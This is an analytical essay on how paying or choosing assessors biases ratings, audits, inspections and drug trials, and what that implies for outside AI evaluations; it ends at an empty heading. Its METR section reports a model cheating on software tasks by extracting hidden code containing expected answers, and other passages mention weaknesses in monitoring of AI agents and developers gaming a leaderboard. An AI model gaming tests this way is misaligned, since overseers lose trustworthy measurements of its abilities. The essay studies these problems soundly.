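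S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or that had lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better grade. One would expect this if S&P was pleasing valuable customers. A general change in its standards should have affected the other bonds too.

### Inflated or better informed?

In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), the accounting researcher Bonsall examined the switches at both agencies. He accepted that S&P's ratings rose but questioned whether the earlier, lower ratings had been right. A paying company may show an agency information that it would not give to the public. Suppose S&P had rated a company A on its published accounts, and the company, once a client, showed S&P private forecasts that justified AA. The rating would rise and become more accurate.

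To test this, Bonsall looked at what happened after the ratings. More optimistic ratings by the agency that charged issuers predicted higher profits in later years. Where the two kinds of agency differed, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for the bonds tended to be smaller, which usually means that traders worry less that someone else knows more. After an agency switched to charging issuers, its ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of an agency that still charged investors.

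These findings weaken the case that the whole rise was a favour to customers, but an agency can become both more generous to its clients and better at telling strong companies from weak ones. The rise was concentrated in weaker bonds, which could reflect either generosity or better information, since weaker companies may have had the most private information to offer.

Default rates can help show whether an agency rates its paying clients higher because it knows more about them or as a favour. If it is doing them a favour, they should default more often than other companies with the same rating. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* applied this test in India, where the researchers had data on what each issuer paid each agency. An agency that also sold an issuer other services rated its securities 0.3 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher than other agencies did, and the difference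 grew with the amount the issuer paid for those services. Companies that had paid for other services also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, so better information is unlikely to explain their higher ratings.

The Indian result concerns side business, such as Accenture's with Anthropic, rather than the fee for the assessment itself. The evidence from the 1970s on that fee is mixed. Bonsall's argument also applies less directly to AI, because evaluators can get private information without being paid by the developer. METR, for example, has employee-like access at Anthropic and refuses developers' fees. If private information makes assessments more accurate, that is a reason to give evaluators deep access, but not obviously a reason to let developers pay them.

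### When investors pay

Charging investors instead of issuers is one possible way to reduce bias in credit ratings. The main test is Egan-Jones, a smaller American agency funded by investor subscriptions. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared its corporate bond ratings with those of three agencies that charge issuers and found that neither way of paying was consistently better. Of those three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate.

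Egan-Jones did behave differently in other ways. It changed its ratings more often and made fewer sudden downgrades of several notches, but it also reversed itself more often. Markets reacted more strongly to rating changes by the agencies that charge issuers. A single investor-paid agency can't show what investor payment does in general, because its results could reflect its size or methods. But the difference between S&P and Fitch shows how much agencies can differ even when the same kind of customer pays them.

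An earlier study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite, also compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Payment may therefore matter most for an agency's valuable clients, and an average over all clients could hide that.

Investors can have their own reasons to want a wrong rating. An investor with a long position owns a bond or share and gains if its price rises, while one with a short position gains if it falls. In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, Tang, Peytcheva and Li asked graduate business students to act as rating analysts. Each student received a credit rating model's output for two companies, one safer than the other, and learned whether an important client of the agency had a long or short position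 in them. Students gave higher ratings when the client was long and lower ratings when it was short. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated, and presumably more likely to notice a wrong rating.

Students in an experiment have no careers or reputations at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals. But the situation was realistic. In January 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission penalised Egan-Jones for false statements in an application for official recognition. The firm had said it did not know whether its subscribers were long or short in particular securities, but its staff knew some clients' positions, and at least three times someone had passed that information to Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst.

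*Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* (2024) found a similar bias in Egan-Jones's real ratings. When more of its clients held a company's securities, Egan-Jones rated the company more optimistically and less accurately, and was slower to downgrade it. The researchers think Egan-Jones was trying to keep its subscribers by giving ratings that let them buy riskier bonds with higher returns. This supports Cole and Cooley's point that the buyers of bonds may want inflated ratings too.

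AI evaluators would face the same problem if customers, insurers or governments, rather than developers, paid them. A government that had built a model into its defence systems might not welcome a report that the model was unsafe. A rival company, or a donor convinced that AI is dangerous, would have the opposite bias. Tang, Peytcheva and Li's result suggests that giving other experts enough access to notice a slanted report would offer some protection.

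Researchers could also make the 1974 comparison of S&P and Moody's with AI evaluators. If pooled or government money replaces Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture, as Anthropic proposes for the long term, the evaluator will stay the same while its source of funding changes, as happened at S&P. An evaluator whose funding had not changed could serve as the comparison, as Moody's did, provided that both tested the same models and reported their results on a common scale. Credit agencies already had a scale of letter grades, thousands of bonds to grade, and defaults to count afterwards. AI evaluators have few models to compare, no shared grades, and no event as clear as a missed payment to show that a grade was wrong.

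## What do company audits, inspections and drug trials show?

Outside Gujarat, researchers have seldom been able to change who chooses or pays the assessor, so they make narrower comparisons. They compare companies that replaced their auditor with companies that didn't, car testing stations that have rivals nearby with isolated ones, and drug trials that manufacturers sponsored with trials that others paid for. The results range from no measured bias among accountants who also sell consulting to their clients, to favourable conclusions being about a third more common in trials that a manufacturer sponsored.

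### Replacing an auditor to avoid a warning

An audit of a company's accounts ends in a short published opinion, and most opinions are clean. An auditor who has substantial doubt that the company can survive another year must add a going-concern warning, which can push down the share price and make it harder to raise money. Managers therefore have a reason to look for an auditor who won't add one, a practice accountants call opinion shopping.

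Early American studies compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first one. They found no general improvement and concluded that opinion shopping was futile. But last year's opinion is a poor guide to what the old auditor would have written this year. Suppose a company gets a clean opinion and then loses its biggest customer. The auditor hints that a warning is coming, the company replaces the auditor, and the new one issues a clean opinion. The opinions before and after the switch are both clean, so the comparison misses the shopping.

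Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, instead estimated the opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about changing auditors. Using data on companies that kept their auditors and companies that changed them, he estimated how the chance of an unfavourable opinion depended on a company's finances, its previous opinion and whether its auditor was new. He then predicted this chance for every company, both with its existing auditor and with a new one. Among British companies from 1988 to 1994, those that could expect a better opinion from a new auditor were more likely to switch.

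Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, repeated the test on American companies from 1996 to 1998. The companies dismissed their auditor 828 times and kept it 18,445 times. He attributed 142 of the dismissals, or 17 per cent, to opinion shopping. In those cases, a new auditor was on average 18 percentage points less likely than the old one to give an unfavourable opinion. In the other 686, a new auditor was 1.7 points more likely to do so. Across all 828 dismissals, the chance of an unfavourable opinion was on average less than 2 points lower with a new auditor, which helps explain why the earlier studies found no effect.

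The 17 per cent depends on a guess about motives. Lennox counted a dismissal as shopping whenever his model predicted a better opinion from a new auditor, but some of those companies may have wanted only a lower fee. Few companies gave a reason for the dismissal, though the result held when he left out those that did. The behaviour of the companies' directors is better evidence. Most of the companies had an audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the auditor. These committees approved 65 per cent of ordinary dismissals but only 38 per cent of those Lennox classed as shopping.

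The companies dismissed the auditors anyway, and independent directors were more likely to leave committees that had disapproved. Lennox's result suggests that the board committees due to receive AI evaluators' reports under the White House accord may recognise opinion shopping but be unable to stop it.

### Were the new auditors too lenient?

A company that shops for a clean opinion may deserve one, since its old auditor could have been too quick to raise the alarm. In *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014) tried to distinguish honest disagreements from searches for an auditor who would give way under pressure. They applied Lennox's method to about 30,000 yearly records of American companies from 2004 onwards, including 2,524 changes of auditor. If companies were mainly looking for such auditors, their accounts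 should be worse after the change.

Companies that had switched auditors to get a better opinion had worse accounts. They had to correct their published accounts more often than companies that had stayed put or switched for other reasons, and their reported profits depended more on managers' estimates. They also paid their new auditors more, which Choi and colleagues interpret as a sign of lost independence, although a risky client also takes more work to audit. According to an American Accounting Association release about the published study, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, had changed little. DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018) found that after a switch, companies more often changed their accounting estimates in ways that raised profits, which is another sign of lenient auditors.

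*Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) found contrary evidence among American clients that moved from one office of an audit firm to another between 2000 and 2017. These clients also managed to avoid going-concern warnings. But the successful ones tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy, choose offices that raised few false alarms, and report more reliable earnings afterwards, so they seem to have been leaving overcautious offices.

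The two results are compatible if the harm comes mainly from leaving the audit firm. A new office of the same firm follows the same rules and shares its reputation, while a new firm may have lower standards. Spanish data roughly fit this explanation. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies obtained more favourable opinions by changing audit firm, but not by changing the partner in charge. An earlier study found that companies in China shopped for opinions between partners, so the pattern may depend on how closely firms supervise their own staff.

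### Do consulting fees buy leniency?

Enron's collapse in 2001 persuaded many people that consulting fees corrupt audits. In 2000 the company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. But many companies bought consulting from their auditors without collapsing, so one scandal can't show how often the fees affect audits.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, tested across many companies whether consulting income made auditors lenient. If it did, auditors that earned more of it from a client should have been less likely to issue a going-concern warning. They found no significant link between warnings and consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. The result held under several changes to the method, including one that allowed for fees and opinions influencing each other.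 The researchers attributed this to auditors having more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain from compromising their independence.

The finding may also reflect a weak test. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that measures such as going-concern warnings are too blunt to detect the bias. Suppose 1,000 troubled companies buy a lot of consulting and 1,000 buy little. In each group, 150 plainly need a warning and always get one. Another 100 are borderline, and honest auditors would warn 50 of them. If consulting fees halved the borderline warnings in the first group, 175 of its companies would get a warning, compared with 200 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven, so a study of this size would probably report no significant effect.

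The choices of Andersen's other clients give some support to the argument about reputation. When the firm collapsed in 2002, they all had to find a new auditor, and many could follow their old audit team to its new employer. Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007) found in *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change* that companies whose shareholders had more reason to worry about the managers were more likely to switch to a different team. At least some companies apparently thought investors would notice who checked the accounts.

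### Car emissions tests

In New York State, private garages and dealers test cars for excess pollution, and the owner chooses the station. The state fixes the price, so stations compete on service, and owners most want their cars to pass. Failing a car makes its owner 11 per cent less likely to return to that station the next year. This is a serious loss for the station, because servicing one ageing car can bring in more than $2,000 a year.

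Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They compared pass rates by the number of rival stations within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks), allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the area. Each extra rival raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points on average. Since 93 per cent of cars pass, this is like passing a little over one in every 100 cars that would otherwise fail. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until the fifth or sixth. The researchers estimated that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

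Nobody retested the cars, and stations don't choose their locations at random, so streets with many garages might have better mechanics or better-kept cars. Bennett and colleagues concede that they cannot definitively show that competition caused the difference. But they found the effect only where a station could gain business by cheating and could do so easily:

- Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby.
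- A mechanic can clear a fault by wiping the car's computer, but this leaves some of the computer's self-checks incomplete. The rules allow two incomplete checks in cars built from 1996 to 2000 and only one in newer cars. Each rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.
- Owners of luxury cars are less inclined to switch stations, and competition did not raise their cars' pass rate.

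New stations responded most strongly to competition. Each nearby rival raised a new station's pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for an established station. Nearly three quarters of new stations closed within two years, so they had little time to win customers, and they could not offer discounts because the price was fixed.

These effects are small compared with the fraud found in other studies. Studies in California, Mexico and New York, mostly of an older test that was easier to cheat, estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when emissions limits were tightened, more than half of the cars that the new limits should have put at risk of failing passed immediately. Even a station with no close rival wants the owner's repair business, and the owner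 can drive further for a second opinion. Competition therefore probably adds only a little to the bias from testing one's own customers.

### Factory audits

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditing firms to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. These audits can fail badly. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a respected standard, and weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

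*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) used 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all from one large auditing firm and dated 2004 to 2009. Every factory had at least two audits, so the study could compare audits of the same factory and rule out the effect of fixed differences such as location or industry. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They reported 8 per cent fewer when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did.

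The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so the study comes closer to isolating the effect of payment than the Gujarat experiment, where plants under the old system both chose and paid their auditors. This difference may be one reason the bias was much smaller. Another is that a brand reads the report and can send its own staff to the factory.

Payment was also only one of several things that changed the count.

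| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported per audit |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The best-trained member had taken seven more training courses | About 1 more |

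The auditing firm assigned staff mainly by language and availability, so these differences are unlikely to have arisen because certain teams got the worst factories. Short and colleagues suggest that female auditors may search more persistently, and that workers, who are mostly women in these industries, talk more openly to them. They could not test this explanation because they had no data on each factory's workforce. The lower count for returning auditors fits the psychologists' account of moral seduction, but it could also arise because auditors stop noticing things in places they know.

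Seven extra training courses changed the findings by more than the source of the fee did. Researchers who compare AI evaluators without allowing for skill could therefore mistake an inexperienced evaluator for a compromised one, or overlook a compromised evaluator because it is very good at finding problems.

The estimate for payment has two weaknesses. First, the researchers allowed for each brand's home country but not for the brand itself. If brands that pay for audits also demand stricter ones, part of the 8 per cent is due to those demands. Interviewees told Short and colleagues that the decision about who paid did not depend on a supplier's record, but this does not rule out differences between brands. Second, nobody rechecked the factories, so a higher count is not necessarily more accurate.

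The written reports may also leave out the worst problems. Human Rights Watch interviewed auditors who had worked on audits where the supplier, rather than the brand, chose and paid the auditing firm. They described requests to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails. A count based on the reports would miss these findings. An AI developer could also ask an evaluator to share serious findings outside the written report, and the evaluator could still truthfully say that it had told the company everything.

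### Drug trials

Drug companies sponsor many of the trials that test their own products. The main summary of the evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, a non-profit network that assesses medical research. It covers 75 papers, each of which compared drug or device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with other studies.

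The review reports its findings as risk ratios, where 1 would mean that favourable findings were equally common in sponsored and independent studies. For results on whether a treatment worked, the ratio was 1.27, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of 1.19 to 1.37. If 50 in every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. For the researchers' conclusions, the ratio was 1.34, or 67 in every 100 on the same assumption, with an interval of 1.19 to 1.51. Data on harmful side effects were too sparse to show whether favourable findings were more common in sponsored studies, as the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

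Sponsored studies also drew more generous conclusions from their results than independent studies did. Their conclusions were less likely to agree with their own data, with a ratio of 0.83.

These figures don't by themselves prove bias, because companies may sponsor better drugs. A company usually pays for a large trial only after smaller ones have gone well, whereas a public funder may want to test a treatment that doctors doubt. Sponsored trials would then succeed more often even if everyone were honest. Oostrom largely answers this objection by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors.

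Companies' direct comparisons of rival drugs point the same way. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed company-sponsored comparisons of schizophrenia drugs. In 90 per cent of them, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. The drugs cannot all be better than one another, so differences in quality cannot explain the pattern.

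### How a sound trial can favour its sponsor

The Cochrane reviewers also compared the studies on the standard quality checks, which cover whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, hid the assignments from those enrolling patients, kept patients and doctors from knowing who got what (blinding), followed patients to the end, and reported all planned outcomes. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of these checks and better on blinding, so the reviewers concluded that the checks cannot explain the industry bias. The checks cover how researchers carry out a trial and report its planned outcomes, but a sponsor can influence the result before the trial starts and after it ends.

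Before a drug trial starts, the sponsor can choose a weak competitor for its drug. Suppose a new drug helps 50 patients in 100, and the existing drug helps 50 at its usual dose but only 40 at a low dose. A sponsor who tests the new drug against the low dose will probably get a clearly better result, even if the trial is carried out perfectly. Testing against a high dose can help the sponsor just as much, because the older drug will then cause more side effects. Heres and colleagues found potential sources of bias in the doses, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording of the reports.

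The sponsor can also choose a favourable question. A trial might measure blood pressure after 12 weeks even though patients care about heart attacks over ten years. Its result could be correct but of little use to doctors deciding whether to prescribe the drug. The quality checks would not reveal this, because the researchers answered the question they set out to answer.

After a trial, the sponsor may be able to keep a disappointing result out of the journals. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) could measure this in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* because companies had registered their antidepressant trials with the American drug regulator. The regulator judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive,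 and only 3 were published as negative. As a result, 94 per cent of the published trials appeared positive, while the regulator judged only 51 per cent of all the trials positive.

AI developers have similar opportunities. An evaluator could carefully test whether a model helps novices make a known pathogen when the greater danger is that it helps experts, and a backcheck would still confirm the result. The pharmaceutical record suggests asking who chose the question and the comparison, and how many other tests were run, before asking whether the evaluator did the work properly.

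### When bias is large and when it is small

The size of the bias seems to depend on how much room the assessor has for judgment, how likely someone is to check the work, and how many competitors the customer could switch to. No study has varied all three at once. Studies in different fields also measured bias differently, using passes, violations or conclusions, so their figures cannot be ranked against each other. But comparisons within some fields give clues about each factor.

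A tight standard leaves less room for favours. The best example is New York's emissions tests, where allowing one incomplete self-check instead of two was enough to remove the detectable effect of competition. Going-concern warnings depend on whether an auditor has "substantial doubt", which honest accountants can interpret differently, and companies do manage to shop for favourable opinions. A standard also has to cover the right things. The rules for drug trials are strict about how trials are carried out, but bias appears in how they are designed and published, which the rules cover least.

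Checks help when someone can detect a false finding and penalise whoever made it. American auditors, who face lawsuits and investors with money at stake, showed no measurable bias from consulting fees. Gujarat's pollution auditors, whose reports the regulator barely read, invented readings on a large scale. Occasional checks may not be enough. New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of testing stations in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licences, but stations with rivals nearby were still more lenient than those without.

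More competition among assessors tends to increase bias when their customers want leniency. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) found that companies succeeded in seeking out auditors who would give clean opinions on their safeguards against accounting errors, mainly in places where audit firms competed hard for clients. The emissions data suggest that the first few competitors cause most of the increase in bias, and that newcomers are the most willing to be lenient.

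AI evaluation has loose standards and few outside checks, both of which favour a large bias. It also has few evaluators, which should limit shopping for a lenient one for now. If demand brings in many new firms before there are settled standards and outside checks, all three conditions will favour bias.

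## Is there evidence of bias in AI evaluations themselves?

There is very little direct evidence. A brief search of the research literature found no study that compares evaluators' findings on the same AI models by who paid or chose the evaluator, as researchers have done for pollution audits in Gujarat and Standard & Poor's bond ratings. The evidence on AI is limited to a few incidents from 2024 to 2026. In some, a developer had the means to influence an outside result, and in others, evaluators published findings that a developer might have preferred to hide. These incidents show how influence could work, but not how often it happens or how much it changes the results.

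### The closest experiments

Dave and colleagues simulated the evaluation market. In one version of the simulation, the evaluator is a company that receives money from funders and charges a fee when a developer submits a model. A developer with a large budget can submit many versions and benefit from the best score. The researchers also removed the usual delay before scores come out, to make score inflation as large as possible. They chose the developers' budgets themselves, so the simulation illustrates how fees could inflate scores but can't show whether they do.

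Other experiments use real scores, but the evaluators are language models, which might favour models from their own company. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested this by giving about 450 identical transcripts to graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three graders rated Anthropic's models higher than the rest, the other two companies' graders by 0.39 and 0.35 points on a five-point scale, which suggests that the models did behave better. After the researchers adjusted for how generously each grader scored, the remaining favouritism was 0.01 points.

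A smaller experiment, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), was less reassuring. One model from each of four companies answered 50 open-ended medical questions, and each model then graded all 200 answers. The safety ranking based on OpenAI's grader alone changed when each model was scored by the other three companies' models instead. But with only one model per company, the researchers could not tell whether a grader was favouring its own company or just answers written in its own style.

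The design is close to what is needed, since several graders score the same material. But a language model has no contract or access to lose, so even a result of zero would reveal little about organisations that could lose either.

### A benchmark with a hidden sponsor

The best-known conflict of interest in AI testing concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the web forum LessWrong, pointed out that the first four versions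 of the benchmark's paper did not mention OpenAI's support and that many contributors had not known about it.

In reply, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see them and their solutions. Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. But the contract had not stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

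The terms left Epoch AI some independence. It could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It was also finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that had learned the other solutions in training should do worse on these 50.

That is a sensible safeguard, but 50 problems is a small sample. Suppose a model solved 30 per cent of 250 problems whose solutions its developer had, and 20 per cent of 50 equally hard problems whose solutions it had not seen. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The smaller set could therefore reveal that a model had memorised most of the answers, but it would often miss a modest advantage.

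The episode shows that a contract can keep a conflict of interest secret, and readers of other benchmarks and reports have no way to rule this out. It does not show that o3's score was too high.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Selective reporting of favourable scores is better documented. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores models by users' votes. Each user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published the score of only one. In early 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta ahead of its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

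To measure what a developer could gain, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model without telling the site's organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was statistical noise. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so two measurements of the same model will typically differ by about 15. But a company can exploit such noise by entering many copies and keeping the best result. If it entered 27 identical copies with that margin of error, its score would be about 21 points too high on average, until more votes came in.

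The two sides disagreed more sharply about how large the gain is in practice. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation. One part of their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while another reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimated that a developer that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new users voted on the released model.

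LMArena probably has the better argument about the lasting effect, since new votes dilute the effect of early luck. A temporary gain can still matter, because customers and journalists are most likely to look at a score when a model is new. LMArena partly conceded this, saying that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

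Testing several versions also has a good purpose, since it helps a company find the best one. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model was more than chance would usually produce, so voters probably did prefer one of them. Publishing the preferred version's score would not mislead anyone if the company released that same version. LMArena says it publishes scores only for publicly available models, but Singh and colleagues say that nothing guarantees the released version is the one tested. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, complained that LMArena skipped the main issue in its first reply. If companies can quietly withdraw the scores they dislike, the public never learns how well their other versions did.

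Both sides of this argument had a stake in it. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, which they disclosed, and LMArena was defending its own product. But LMArena cited almost the same pair of scores for the identical copies in its reply, so the measurement is not in dispute. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a developer may test at once, for example to three. LMArena instead promised to state explicitly that any developer may test several.

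Scores on the Arena could rise because developers that tested privately chose which result to show, even though voters were not biased towards those developers and did not know which model they were judging.

### Reports that a developer could block

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote in a footnote that it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that METR did not change any conclusions or its tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

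The report also shows how much an evaluator's judgment can affect a result. METR measures the length of a software task by how long a person would need to complete it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

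| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. An evaluator that wanted to please OpenAI could have published only the first and truthfully called it the standard method, and outsiders would have had no reason to suspect anything. METR concluded that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and it based this partly on test scores that OpenAI had supplied. If those scores were not public, OpenAI could have blocked this kind of conclusion, though perhaps it had less reason to block this kind than any other.

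Anthropic had even broader rights over METR's November 2026 report on how fast the company's research was accelerating, and could redact anything in the roughly 100 pages METR submitted. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) quotes the main result, METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

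The public can check part of METR's findings. METR was able to publish an estimate that Anthropic's own index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also judged that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, about 80 per cent according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate of AI's share is much more uncertain, and readers cannot see most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR conceded that readers must trust its judgement more than is ideal.

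METR appears not to have simply accepted what Anthropic's staff told it. In informal polls, employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because they had put little effort into their answers. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. The researchers also disclosed that their understanding of possible obstacles to further progress had changed several times during the work.

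It is less clear that Anthropic disliked the result. Dario Amodei had called for slower AI development while METR was working, so a finding that his company was speeding up was awkward. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever. Some investors would welcome news that a company was improving its product twice as fast. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that METR had "complete independence" in reaching them.

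A better example of an unwelcome finding is METR's May 2026 review of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do research unaided in key areas. METR and other outside evaluators have also published weaknesses in the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own AI agents.

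These reports are good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI do not suppress all criticism. They are weaker evidence about evaluators in general, because METR refuses fees and discloses its terms. An evaluator that depended on a developer for its income and had agreed not to discuss its contract would probably not include a footnote disclosing those terms.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a company's employees are willing to tell them. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, who included a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research. Balesni had also worked on the inquiry.

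Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to those contacts. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and the IT department had not removed it.

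OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said all three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed the full statement from OpenAI's research leaders, who said an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. The leaders did not say what the breach was, and METR declined to comment.

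The public evidence cannot settle who is right. In posts that appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason for his dismissal was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. OpenAI may also have had good grounds that it could not discuss, for legal reasons or to protect the secrets involved.

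The dismissals could bias later evaluations whoever is right about them. Suppose ten employees know about a fault in a monitoring system, and each has a 20 per cent chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has an 89 per cent chance of hearing about it. If the employees become nervous and each one's chance of mentioning it falls to 5 per cent, the evaluator's chance of hearing about it falls to 40 per cent. The evaluator would then write a more favourable report without being lenient or even knowing that anything had changed.

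It is not known whether staff became more cautious. The three researchers said that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid, and they asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, expected people to speak less freely, including at other companies. He quotes Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, who argued that embedded evaluation depends on safety researchers having clear lines of trust with both executives and evaluators. The dismissed researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November.

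### Why the incidents can't settle the question

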